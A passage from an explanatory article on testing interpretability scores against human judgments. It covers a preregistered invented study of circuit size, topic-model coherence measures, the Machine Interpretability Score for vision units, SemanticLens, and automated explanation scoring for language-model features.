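which is 67% for a correlation of 0.5, 58% for 0.25 and 75% for 0.7. The researchers decide that a score that picks the clearer circuit less than two times in three isn't worth using. They then register three possible verdicts:

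- Supported: the whole 95% interval lies above 0.5.
- Refuted: the whole interval lies below 0.5.
- Undecided: the interval contains 0.5.

To calculate the interval, they convert the correlation to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and convert both results back to correlations. For 120 independent circuits and an observed correlation of 0.45, *z* is 0.485 and the margin is 0.181, which gives an interval from 0.29 to 0.58. The verdict is undecided, even though the *p*-value is below 0.000001. With the same number of circuits, a correlation of 0.25 has an interval from 0.07 to 0.41, which refutes the score even though the correlation is also significant (*p* = 0.006).

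The 120 circuits come from only four models, so they aren't independent. If one model is unusually clear throughout, all 30 of its circuits will be clearer than their size predicts, and the pooled data will contain less information than 120 independent circuits would. The last column of the table assumes that, because of this clustering, the 120 circuits provide only as much information as 40 independent ones.

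| Observed correlation | 120 independent circuits | Worth 40 independent circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.41, refuted | −0.07 to 0.52, undecided |
| 0.45 | 0.29 to 0.58, undecided | 0.16 to 0.67, undecided |
| 0.65 | 0.53 to 0.74, supported | 0.42 to 0.80, undecided |

Researchers who ignore clustering can therefore refute or support a score too quickly. The invented study applies its threshold to the average within-model correlation, which removes differences in overall clarity between the models, and gets the interval by resampling tasks. With only four models, researchers can't correct for clustering in this way when the claim is about pooled circuits.

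Small studies will often end undecided. With 120 independent circuits, any observed correlation between about 0.35 and 0.62 leaves the result undecided. A score with a true correlation of 0.6 would be supported only about a third of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 380 circuits. Noise in the ratings makes the threshold harder to reach. With six raters, the noise ceiling is 0.89, so a score needs a true correlation of 0.56 to produce an observed 0.5. With a single rater, the ceiling is 0.63 and the score needs a true correlation of 0.79. The researchers therefore also register that the threshold applies to the raw correlation, before any correction for noise.

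### Topic models that scored well and read badly

Researchers who study topic models have twice relied on an automatic measure that was later found to match human judgments poorly. A topic model sorts a collection of documents into themes and represents each theme by its most probable words. People explore the collection through these themes, but researchers used to judge the models by how well they predicted words in unseen documents.

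In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether topic models that predicted better also had clearer topics. They trained three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. In their word intrusion task, crowd workers saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with one that didn't belong, such as "apple" among five animals, and had to find the intruder. In a second task, they saw the start of a document alongside four topics and picked the topic the model had not assigned to the document. Eight people did each job.

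The correlated topic model predicted the words of unseen documents best, by average rank, in five of six comparisons, but people generally did worst on its topics. Within each kind of model, better prediction also tended to go with worse word-intrusion results, though each trend line is based on only three models per collection. These results gave researchers good reason to stop treating accurate prediction as a sign of clear topics.

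Many of them switched to coherence measures such as normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which is high when a topic's words occur close together in a reference collection more often than expected by chance. Lau, Newman and Baldwin found in 2014 that NPMI correlated with human judgments, and later researchers relied on that result for new kinds of model. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that claimed more coherent topics from neural networks and found that none included a systematic human evaluation.

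The team then compared a classical topic model with two neural ones on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics per model and collection. At least 15 crowd workers judged each topic, either by word intrusion or by rating from 1 to 3 how related its words were. One of the neural models, D-VAE, had clearly the highest NPMI. Workers did better at word intrusion on D-VAE's topics but gave the classical model's topics higher ratings.

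Across topics, the automatic measures' correlations with the average human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48. All were significant, but Hoyle and colleagues judged them too weak to justify choosing models by these measures. The three-verdict rule gives a similar answer. If the 150 topics from each collection were independent, NPMI's best correlation, 0.48, would have an interval from 0.35 to 0.59, and the verdict would be undecided. On the same *New York Times* topics, but with word intrusion as the criterion and a different reference collection, NPMI's correlation was only 0.27. Its interval would run from 0.11 to 0.41, which would refute NPMI.

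They also measured how often comparing models by automatic score would produce a false winner. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics, treated each set as a model and compared their scores. Depending on the measure, 19% to 48% of the significant differences in automatic score had no matching difference in human scores. To decide what counted as matching, they calculated the smallest gap that their study could reliably rule out, which was 0.05 for the share of intruders found and 0.11 for the ratings. This is reasonable when nobody knows what difference matters, but the threshold then depends on how many people took part, unlike one based on intended use, such as the 0.5 above.

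Some evidence supports coherence measures. Lim and Lauw (2023), in *Large-Scale Correlation Analysis of Automated Metrics for Topic Models*, found some correlation between these measures and human judgment, especially for general collections of text. Their later article, *Aligning human and computational coherence evaluations*, sampled topics in a new way meant to reduce bias. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, object that Lim and Lauw's topics were artificial and did not come from a topic model.

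*ProxAnn* used a criterion closer to how people work with topics. Participants read several documents from a topic, wrote a label for it and judged how well seven more documents fitted the label. A topic did well if these judgments matched the model's ranking of the documents. Over 24 topics from each of two collections, NPMI's Kendall correlations with this criterion were between −0.18 and 0.01. This is a clear failure for the Wikipedia topics, because a ranking of topics based on one person's judgments had correlations of 0.34 and 0.41 with the rest of the group's. For the other collection, summaries of US Congress bills, the equivalent correlations were only 0.09 and 0.18. Almost any score would have done badly there, so NPMI's failure on the bills is weak evidence against it.

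The same team warns against relying on fixed thresholds. On two topics, a language model's judgments correlated with people's at only 0.48 and 0.58, but the ratings were often nearly the same. The team recommends basing thresholds on concrete examples. Researchers in the invented study can do this by looking at pairs of practice circuits before they settle on a threshold of 0.5, and by publishing the ten circuits on which size and understanding disagree most.

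### Disagreements to name in advance

A score can pass the threshold within every model and still fail in other ways. A falsifying disagreement is a mismatch between the score and the human criterion that researchers say beforehand would refute a particular claim. The invented study registers five such disagreements. Its human criterion is the gain in prediction accuracy, from 0 (no better than the baseline) to 1 (every answer right).

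| Disagreement | Rule | Claim it refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed order | Of the smallest and largest models, the one with smaller circuits on average has the lower gain | Circuit size ranks these models by clarity |
| Different offset | At 32 edges, the expected gains in the smallest and largest models differ by more than 0.10 | An edge count means the same in every model |
| Different slope | With each doubling of edges, gain falls less than half as fast in one of these two models as in the other | A given reduction in size is worth the same in every model |
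| Unusable items | More than 6 of the 24 smallest circuits have a gain below 0.10 | A small circuit is one that people can use |
| No effect of training | The trained model's circuit is smaller than that of an untrained copy in fewer than 24 of 30 tasks | Circuit size reflects what the model has learned |

For the first three rules, the researchers again look at the whole 95% interval. A difference in offset of 0.15 with an interval from 0.11 to 0.19 refutes the claim, while the same difference with an interval from 0.02 to 0.28 leaves it undecided.

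Two models can be enough to refute a score if human judgments rank them in the opposite order, though even four are too few to confirm that the score ranks models correctly. In the invented study, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 4 percentage points of accuracy. With a baseline of 50%, this is 0.08 on the gain scale, so a reversal has to reach about two standard errors, or 0.16, to be distinguishable from noise. The researchers must also choose the correction for guessing in advance, since such a correction reversed the order of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32.

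The rule names the two models in advance because a researcher who looks for a reversal after seeing the results will usually find one. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) compares six kinds of topic model on articles from philosophy of science journals. Top2Vec had the highest automatic coherence, but five philosophy students doing the word intrusion task found only 69% of the intruders in its topics. They found 90% in the topics from BERTopic, which had the second-lowest coherence. This 21-point gap is hard to dismiss, although the team cautions that its confidence intervals are wide. But six models form 15 pairs, and this is the most striking of them. The rank correlation over all six models is −0.6, with an exact *p*-value of 0.24, so the study doesn't establish that coherence generally ranks models backwards.

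**Offset and slope.** Suppose a circuit with 32 edges has an expected gain of 0.60 in the smallest model and 0.45 in the largest, and doubling the number of edges lowers the gain by 0.08 in both. Edge count then predicts the gain equally well within each model, as in dataset A above, but a 32-edge circuit in the largest model is as hard to follow as one with about 117 edges in the smallest. D-VAE may be a real example of a different offset. Its Wikipedia topics had an average NPMI of 0.256, against 0.156 for the classical model, but its ratings were not correspondingly better. Researchers could correct for an offset by collecting human judgments for every new model, but then the score would no longer save them that work.

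Now suppose that each doubling of circuit size lowers the gain by 0.08 in the smallest model but only 0.02 in the largest. Gao and colleagues found that circuits were 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones, which is four halvings. That reduction would raise the gain by 0.32 in the smallest model and by 0.08 in the largest. A researcher who had tested the score only on small models would greatly overestimate the benefit of smaller circuits in large ones.

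The score can correlate strongly with human judgments even when there is a group of small circuits that nobody understands. This matters to someone who uses the score to choose which circuits to study. The rule on unusable items allows for a few failures because one circuit's gain, measured from 72 answers, has a standard error of about 0.12.

One of Hoyle and colleagues' topics shows why this rule needs caution. It contained words such as "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", and its NPMI of 0.30 was about twice the classical model's average on Wikipedia. Only 23% of participants found the intruder, when guessing would have given 17%. But the words come from the newspaper's property listings, and a reader who knew that might have found the topic perfectly clear, so a fault in the question may have made the item unusable.

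**Untrained models.** This test needs no raters, so the researchers can run it first. They randomize the weights in a copy of each model and prune it for the same tasks. If no pruning run on the untrained copy reaches the target loss, they count that task in the trained model's favor. If the untrained copy often yields circuits as small as the trained model's, pruning is creating much of what the score measures, and even a strong correlation with human judgments would not make the score evidence about what the model learned in training.

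Each extra rule gives a sound score another chance to fail by bad luck. If each of the five rules had a 2.5% chance of failing a sound score, and the rules were independent, such a score would fail at least one of them about 12% of the time. For this reason, a failure counts only against the claim in its own row. For example, a score with a different offset can still help someone choose among the circuits of one model.

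### When people understand the circuit but not the model

If a circuit is readable but unfaithful, the score and the human criterion may still agree perfectly, because both concern the diagram.

Suppose that a 10-edge circuit makes the same choice as the full model on 90% of new examples and that an 80-edge circuit for the same task does so on 99%. Both pass the invented study's check. A rater predicts the small circuit's choices perfectly but the large circuit's only 95% of the time. If the rater uses those predictions for the full model, the small circuit gives the right answer in 90% of cases. The large one gives it in

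0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 94%

of cases, assuming that the rater's errors are unrelated to the circuit's. (In a two-way choice, a wrong prediction about an unfaithful circuit is right about the model.) The smaller circuit is more readable, but the larger one gives a better understanding of the model.

The study's main questions would not reveal this, because they leave out code on which the circuit and the full model disagree. The researchers therefore add four prediction questions per circuit, using randomly drawn code. They mark the answers against the full model and exclude them from the main criterion, but apply the same threshold of 0.5 to both results. If circuit size passes on the main questions and the random ones refute it, the researchers may claim that smaller circuits are easier to read, but not that they help people understand the model.

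It is reasonable to measure faithfulness separately from interpretability if researchers report the two side by side. But separating them doesn't justify calling a model "more interpretable" for having smaller circuits, since a pruning method could make the circuits smaller by leaving out whatever is hard to explain.

### Finding the cause

A score can be right even when people disagree with it. The raters may lack necessary knowledge, the sample may be unsuitable, or the explanation may hide something that is clear in the circuit. A study of explanations for image classifiers shows how hard it can be to tell whether the score is wrong.

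Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, compared three methods that rate how much each pixel matters to a classifier's decision. They took ten photographs of happy or angry faces and showed only the pixels a method rated highest, starting with 5% of the picture and rising in ten steps to 60%. At each step, 62 people said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they didn't know. The automatic measure was the classifier's accuracy on the same partly hidden pictures.

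People's accuracy gave a clear ranking of the methods, with Guided Backpropagation highest and the plain gradient, the simplest method, lowest. The plain gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel does. The classifier's accuracy gave no consistent ranking, and the plain gradient sometimes came first. The paper's title states that the two kinds of measure are not correlated, but the paper compares ranks and reports no correlation coefficient. It would be fairer to call the question undecided, since the comparison covers only three methods and ten faces.

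The classifier may have been part of the problem. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), the longer version of the study, reports an average F1 score of 0.59 for it, where 1 is perfect. A classifier that often misjudges complete faces is poorly suited to comparing partly hidden ones. Biessmann and Refiano reply that all three methods used the same classifier. That makes the comparison fair but doesn't reduce the noise in the measurements.

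The human task may also have measured the wrong thing. *More Than Words* (2021) distinguishes predicting a model's output from giving the correct label with the help of an explanation, and Biessmann and Refiano's participants did the second. A picture that leaves the mouth visible helps people recognise a smile whether or not the classifier used the mouth. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw Guided Backpropagation tended to give the same wrong answer more often. Biessmann and Refiano treat this as a harmful bias, which it is for someone labelling faces, but the same answers would have been correct if the task had been to predict the classifier's output. However, *More Than Words* argues that correct labelling is often closer to practice, since many systems exist to help people label things. The study therefore shows that the automatic measure is a poor guide to which explanations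 help people label faces, but it is weaker evidence about which ones help people understand the classifier.

The invented study includes a check for each possible cause of a bad result.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters or questions | Add six circuits from models built from a written program, whose workings are known | Average gain on these is below 0.5 |
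| Diagram | Give three new raters an hour instead of ten minutes, and a redrawn diagram, for 12 of the circuits | Their gain is higher by at least 0.2 |
| Sample | Compare the spread of circuit sizes with that of all 70 eligible tasks | The spread is less than 80% as wide |
| Score | Compare edge counts across the five pruning runs | The reliability of one run's count is below 0.7 |

The check with known circuits follows *ProxAnn*. Before its main study, *ProxAnn* tested its questions on six groups of Wikipedia articles that already had reliable labels. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.80 and 0.86 on the two main tasks. When agreement on some real topics later fell to between 0.3 and 0.5, the team could attribute the drop mainly to the topics, because people had agreed well on the same questions when the material was clear.

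An unreliable score lowers the correlation just as noisy ratings do. If one run's edge count has a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.6 shrinks to

0.6 × √0.6 × 0.89 = 0.41.

Variation between pruning runs explains a weak result, but the result still counts against the score, because anyone who prunes a circuit once will get an equally unreliable count. Averaging five runs might work better, but the average is a different score and needs its own test.

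### Preventing excuses

If a team can blame any disagreement on the raters, the sample or the diagram, it never has to give up its score. The invented study therefore sets the pass marks in the table in advance, and the person who keeps the key to the codes evaluates the checks before anyone calculates a correlation. A failed check has the same consequence whatever the main result. For example, if raters fail on the known circuits, the correlation is void whether it is 0.1 or 0.7.

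If all the checks pass, the verdict stands. If one fails, the researchers may fix that fault once and repeat the test on circuits from tasks the raters haven't seen. Reanalysing the old circuits isn't enough, because they already know which changes would help. Until the new test is finished, they report the first result with the failed check.

Two of the topic-model studies show how to test an explanation for a bad result. Hoyle and colleagues suspected that D-VAE's topics suffered because they used rare words. Participants said they knew the words over 90% of the time for the other two models but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. When the team removed answers from people who didn't know the words, NPMI's best correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.59, so unfamiliar words were part of the cause. But the best automatic measure still produced a false winner about one time in six, and the new result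 applies only to readers who know the vocabulary.

Prouteau and colleagues checked whether some topic models had received easier questions, since an intruder is harder to spot when its meaning is close to that of the other words. Accuracy fell slightly as similarity rose (*r* = −0.145), and both BERTopic and Top2Vec had probably received easier intruders. Adjusting for this lowered BERTopic's accuracy by 1.35 points and left the ranking of the models unchanged. Top2Vec came last even though its questions were probably easier, so question difficulty doesn't explain its poor result.

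Repeated testing is unlikely to make a weak score pass by luck. With 120 independent circuits, a score with a true correlation of 0.4 would be judged "supported" in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The greater danger is that researchers will treat each refutation as a reason for another study while people keep using the score. The researchers therefore also register that, if the repaired test refutes the score again, they will withdraw the claim and stop describing models with smaller circuits as easier to understand.

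## A vision score tested against people

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) rates single units of image classifiers and appears to have the fullest published validation of any interpretability score. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) designed it in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* to replace the people in the forced-choice task with a program, which picks a photograph by measuring how similar each one is to the reference pictures. Their work came two years before the control experiment showing that people can solve this task partly by elimination.

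The human data came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which had already released its 130,000 responses as a dataset so that others could look for automatic measures. The paper had also tried two simple measures, but neither a clear peak of activation in one part of the picture nor rare activation was meaningfully related to how easy people found a unit to understand. Colin's team later found that models with more confined features were easier to understand, but they were comparing models rather than individual units.

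### From pictures to a number

For each unit, the program searches the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, for the 200 that activate the unit most and the 200 that activate it least. It arranges them into 20 trials, each with nine positive references from the most activating set, nine negative references from the least activating set, and two queries, one from each set. A unit's score therefore depends on its response to about one photograph in 6,400 at each end of its activation range.

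The program compares pictures with DreamSim, a similarity function that represents each picture as a list of numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between two lists. DreamSim's developers tuned it to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike. The score therefore relies on earlier human judgments of images, although no one has to judge the units to compute it.

Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity of a query *q* to a set of references *E*. The strongly activating query is *q*₊, the weakly activating one is *q*₋, and the positive and negative references are *E*₊ and *E*₋. The program first calculates how much more each query resembles the positive references than the negative ones:

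Δ₊ = *s*(*q*₊, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*₊, *E*₋),

Δ₋ = *s*(*q*₋, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*₋, *E*₋).

It then converts the difference between these differences into the probability of a correct choice with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ₊ − Δ₋)/0.16)).

The unit's MIS is the average of *p* over the 20 trials. The number 0.16 is the only fitted parameter. The paper's formula multiplies by it, but *p* could then never exceed about 0.65, and the paper reports scores of 0.99. Dividing by it gives values in the reported range.

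The invented trial below has three references of each kind instead of nine.

| Query | Similarity to positive references | Average | Similarity to negative references | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating | 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Weakly activating | 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The difference between the two differences is 0.25 − (−0.10) = 0.35. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.19, and applying the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.90. If the two queries had resembled the references equally, the probability would have been 0.50, the same as guessing.

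### Agreement with the existing human data

Across the units in the dataset, the MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy, by both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients. Each unit had only about 30 answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated from simulated answers that noise limited the correlation to 0.82. This ceiling is approximate because their simulation treated each unit's observed accuracy as its true accuracy. The square root of the reliability gives a ceiling of 0.87 if observed accuracies average 80% and have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between units, as in the pilot for the nine-model study. The MIS is close to both ceilings. As the team notes, showing that a revised score is better might require more human data.

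The team fitted the parameter on a random 5% of the annotated units, roughly 40 of 767, so that the scores would cover about the same range as human accuracy. Leaving those units out of the test would have been cleaner, but including them probably did little harm. Changing the parameter stretches or compresses all the scores together and hardly alters their order, so the fitting can't explain a high rank correlation.

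The choice of similarity function mattered much more. The correlation across units was only about 0.5 with LPIPS, an older function, and 0.70 with DISTS. DreamSim also does better than both on separate benchmarks of image similarity, which is a good reason to choose it besides its fit to these data.

The figure of 0.80 pools units from all the models. Because the models' average accuracies were similar, it probably reflects mostly agreement within models. To compare models, the team averaged the scores and the human accuracies in each of 14 conditions and found a Pearson correlation of 0.98 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94. However, LPIPS and DISTS did just as well, with Spearman correlations of 0.95 and 0.96, so this test is a weak check on how well a score rates single units.

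The 14 conditions also come from only nine models, two of which people judged in several settings. If the five extra conditions are mostly the harder versions of the task that the earlier study tried on two models, much of the correlation may come from differences in question difficulty. For example, nine models could have scores and accuracies close to 0.80, with standard deviations of 0.02 and no relation between the two. If five harder conditions were added, with score and accuracy equal at 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.70, the Pearson correlation over all 14 would be 0.96, even though the score couldn't rank the nine models by accuracy.

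Spearman's coefficient is more informative here. In the same example it would average about 0.74, well below the published 0.94. If the five harder conditions ranked lowest on both measures, a value of 0.94 would require a rank correlation of at least 0.77 among the nine models. The score therefore probably ranks these models in much the same order as the forced choice does, but the evidence is weaker than a correlation of 0.98 suggests.

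### Predictions about new units

The next test was stronger because Zimmermann and colleagues computed the scores before collecting any human answers. They scored all the units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had yet tested, and selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each model. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both models, and the low-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They recruited 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to do the forced-choice task on these 168 units.

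People did best on the high-scoring units, significantly worse on the random units from the earlier dataset, and significantly worse again on the low-scoring ones. Their accuracy was close to the predicted values. Across the new units, score and accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 and a Spearman correlation of 0.81.

Selecting units with extreme scores inflates the correlation, so the 0.85 doesn't show that the score works better on new units than on old ones. Under the assumptions of the earlier formula, if the selected units' scores were twice as spread out as those of all units, a correlation of 0.63 across all units would produce 0.85 in the sample. The experiment is good evidence that the MIS can find units that people recognise easily and units that baffle them. The evidence for how well it orders the large majority in between comes from the older data.

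The participants saw pictures and instructions but no scores, and they needed no knowledge of neural networks to judge the pictures, so the blinding was better than it could be for circuits. The paper mentions no preregistration and specifies no result that would have refuted the score. These omissions matter more for the choice of coefficient or the exclusion of answers than for the order of the three groups, because the team's prediction of that order followed from the scores.

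### From nine models to 835

The team used the score to rate more than 70 million units from 835 image classifiers. They estimated that repeating the human experiment on that scale would have cost over a billion dollars, while all the paper's experiments took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet scored highest, which fits its reputation among researchers as unusually easy to interpret.

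Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores. The Pearson correlation is −0.54 and the Spearman correlation is −0.59 in the paper's chart, but they are −0.50 and −0.55 in its text. The 835 models aren't independent, since many are variants of the same design. For example, three versions of FlexiViT-Base differ in how long their developers trained them. But even if the 835 models provided only as much evidence as 50 independent ones, the 95% interval for −0.54 would run from −0.71 to −0.31, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

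The study's closest test of model size, as distinct from accuracy, is its comparison of layers. Wider convolutional and linear layers scored higher than narrow ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that widening layers, rather than adding more, might make models more interpretable, but they caution that width may go along with other properties such as depth.

Most of the difference between models came from their worst units. The best units scored around 0.95 in almost every model, but some models had a second group just above 0.5, barely better than guessing. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* links this group to superposition. If that is right, the decline may affect single units but not the features they represent together, as Olah's remarks on superposition would suggest. The paper's own test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had mixed results. In one ResNet-50 layer, SAE features averaged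 up to 0.922, compared with 0.854 for the original units. In a GoogLeNet layer that already averaged 0.912, SAEs had no strong benefit.

The team also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 rounds of training (epochs). Its average score was above chance before training, jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch, and then fell while its accuracy rose. The team tentatively suggests that a network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. The untrained network's units also depended heavily on colour. People can easily recognise a colour detector, so a high score for one is correct, but it reveals little about what the network has learned. A comparison of models should therefore include untrained copies, as the invented study does.

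### What the control experiment changes

The MIS copies the human task, including its opportunity for elimination. Rearranging the formula shows how large a part this can play:

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = [*s*(*q*₊, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*₋, *E*₊)] + [*s*(*q*₋, *E*₋) − *s*(*q*₊, *E*₋)].

The first bracket compares both queries with the positive references. The second compares them with the negative references, as people do when they answer by elimination. In the invented trial, the brackets are 0.25 and 0.10. If the positive references were uninformative, the first bracket would be about zero, but the program would still give the correct choice a probability of 0.65.

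The MIS still predicts people's accuracy on the forced choice, since the people had the same shortcut. The claim that it separates clear units from obscure ones within a model also largely holds. Elimination alone raised people's accuracy on ResNet-50 only to 60%, so it is unlikely to explain the near-perfect scores on that model's 42 best units, though nobody has measured its effect on each unit.

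The ranking of models is less secure. Colin's team measured baselines for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 that differ by 6.4 percentage points, and the average scores of all 835 models span only about 11 points. Differences between models in how much elimination helps could therefore change much of the ranking, as they could in the original human study of model size. They could also explain part of the decline in scores as accuracy rises.

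Researchers could start to settle this without recruiting anyone, by running the program on the control trials. If its results matched people's baselines for the two models, it would be reproducing the shortcut as people use it and could then estimate a baseline for every model. Researchers could also drop the second bracket from the formula. But to find out whether such a score tracks understanding, they would need new human data from a task that people can't solve by elimination, such as pointing or naming, on models that vary widely in accuracy and size.

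*Capability ≠ Interpretability* provides a small start with six vision transformers. Their ImageNet accuracy correlated at −0.48 with pointing, −0.60 with plausibility and −0.48 with agreement between descriptions. These correlations are similar to the MIS result and come from tasks with no wrong alternative to eliminate. With only six models, however, none is significant, and the interval for −0.48 runs from −0.93 to 0.54. It seems fairly safe to say that better classifiers are not reliably clearer, because two different methods gave results in the same direction. The new data are still needed to support a claim that greater capability makes models harder to understand.

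The shortcut would matter more if developers trained networks to score well, which Zimmermann and colleagues propose as a future use. They also warn that this could produce models that "ace our metric" while remaining hard for people to understand. For example, training could enlarge the formula's second bracket by giving each unit a consistent set of pictures that don't activate it, without making the pictures that do activate it more coherent.

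### Two scores with narrower tests

An earlier score used the same human data but was tested much less directly. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) defined an interpretability index as the average similarity, usually measured with LPIPS, between the five images that most activate a unit or a direction. A unit whose top five images are all striped fabrics would score high, and one that responds to cars and cats would score low.

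They didn't compare this index with people's accuracy, but they did test how well a related rule predicted people's individual forced choices in four layers of a ResNet-50. The rule picks whichever query is most similar to any one of the nine positive references. The area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, reached 0.71 in the two earlier layers, and agreement was poorer in the later ones. Unlike the MIS, the rule ignores the negative references, so some of its disagreement with people may come from trials that people solved by elimination.

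Klindt and colleagues sensibly confined their later analyses to an early layer, but they used a ResNet-50 trained on different images. In that layer, directions identified by grouping similar activations scored higher than single neurons. The human test supports this finding only moderately, because it involved a different rule and a differently trained network.

The other work includes its own user studies. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) represents each neuron by the image patches that activate it most. A separate foundation model converts the patches into lists of numbers (vectors). Clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of a neuron's patches. The similarity score compares the average vectors of two neurons. Polysemanticity is high when a program can divide a neuron's patches into two groups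 with little in common.

They ran a separate study of each measure on Amazon Mechanical Turk and report correlations above 0.74 with people's judgments. The table lists these studies alongside the tests of the other two scores.

| Measure | What people did | Whose answers counted | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIS | Chose the photograph that activates a unit more | About 30 per unit in the old data; 236 new participants | 767 random units from nine models; 168 extreme units from two |
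| Index of Klindt and colleagues | The same choice, used to test a related rule | Crowd workers from the old data | Four layers of a ResNet-50 |
| SemanticLens clarity | Rated how easily they saw a common theme, and chose the clearer of two sets | 74 of 90 results | Neurons from the second-to-last layer of three ResNets |
| SemanticLens similarity | Found the odd one out of three sets and rated how similar it was | 59 of 108 results | The same layer of three ResNets |
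| SemanticLens polysemanticity | Counted the themes in a set of 20 patches | 85 of 108 results | The same layer of three ResNets |

Participants in the SemanticLens studies judged sets of pictures and did not have to predict what a neuron would do. The clarity result therefore shows that the measure tracks how coherent a set looks to people, which is closer to felt understanding than to the understanding tested by the forced choice. Control questions helped to identify careless participants. In the clarity study, for example, one of the two sets in a control question mixed patches from many neurons, and Dreyer and colleagues excluded people who too rarely chose the other set as clearer.

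The similarity study had a less suitable exclusion rule. Besides removing inaccurate participants, the team dropped those whose confidence did not fall as expected when they rated the sets more similar. It then tested how well the computed similarity matched those same ratings of confidence and similarity, so the second rule can raise the correlation. Together, the two rules removed 49 of 108 results.

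In that study, the program found the odd one out in over 97% of cases and people in 85.6%. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computed measures can be more reliable than participants, who may have hurried. That may be true for judging which pictures belong together. But a score meant to predict what people understand should also be low where attentive people fail, so outperforming them is not a point in its favour.

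The team also compared ResNets with vision transformers and found the transformers less clear. But people in these user studies judged only ResNet neurons, so the same clarity value might mean something different for transformers.

The two measures also give conflicting results on whether training makes a network easier to interpret. A more extensively trained ResNet-50 with higher accuracy scored as easier to interpret than the standard version on clarity. On the MIS, more accurate models generally scored as harder to interpret, and one ResNet-50 scored as harder as its training continued. Both results could be true, because clarity covered only the second-to-last layer and the MIS covered nearly all of them. However, clarity also fell with longer training when Dreyer and colleagues trained small sets of networks on a few classes of images. Researchers could resolve the conflict by testing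 people on units from the same layer of both versions of ResNet-50, using a task that people can't solve by elimination.

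## Scores for language-model features tested against people

The vision scores compare pictures with other pictures, whereas most scores for language-model features measure how well a written description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. A low score can therefore mean that the feature is obscure, the description is poor, or the language model using the description is weak.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

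Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline. A program records where each SAE feature is active in a large collection of text. A language model, the explainer, reads 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and writes a description of what they have in common. Another language model, the scorer, then uses the description in one of three tasks:

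- Simulation: the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations.
- Detection: the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

Detection and fuzzing usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on items where the right answer is yes and the accuracy on items where it is no. Both are much cheaper than simulation, which needs a prediction for every token. EleutherAI, the research group that developed them, estimated in July 2024 that a small commercial model could score a million features for $125 by detection or fuzzing and for $4,700 by simulation. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated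 at 0.61 with the simulation score, so the measures are related but not interchangeable.

### A feature for "stop" after "don't"

EleutherAI uses a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to illustrate the main difficulty. The description "stop" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every case where the feature is active, but low precision because it also covers "bus stop". The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but lower recall because it misses "stop" after "won't".

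Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 passages contain "stop" once, and that it follows "don't" in 250 of those 1,000 and "won't" in 150. The table shows how each description would score if the scorer applied it perfectly and the feature were equally strong whenever it was active. The detection column uses EleutherAI's mix of 50 passages that activate the feature and 20 random ones that don't.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Simulation on all passages | Detection |
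|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 40% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 63% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

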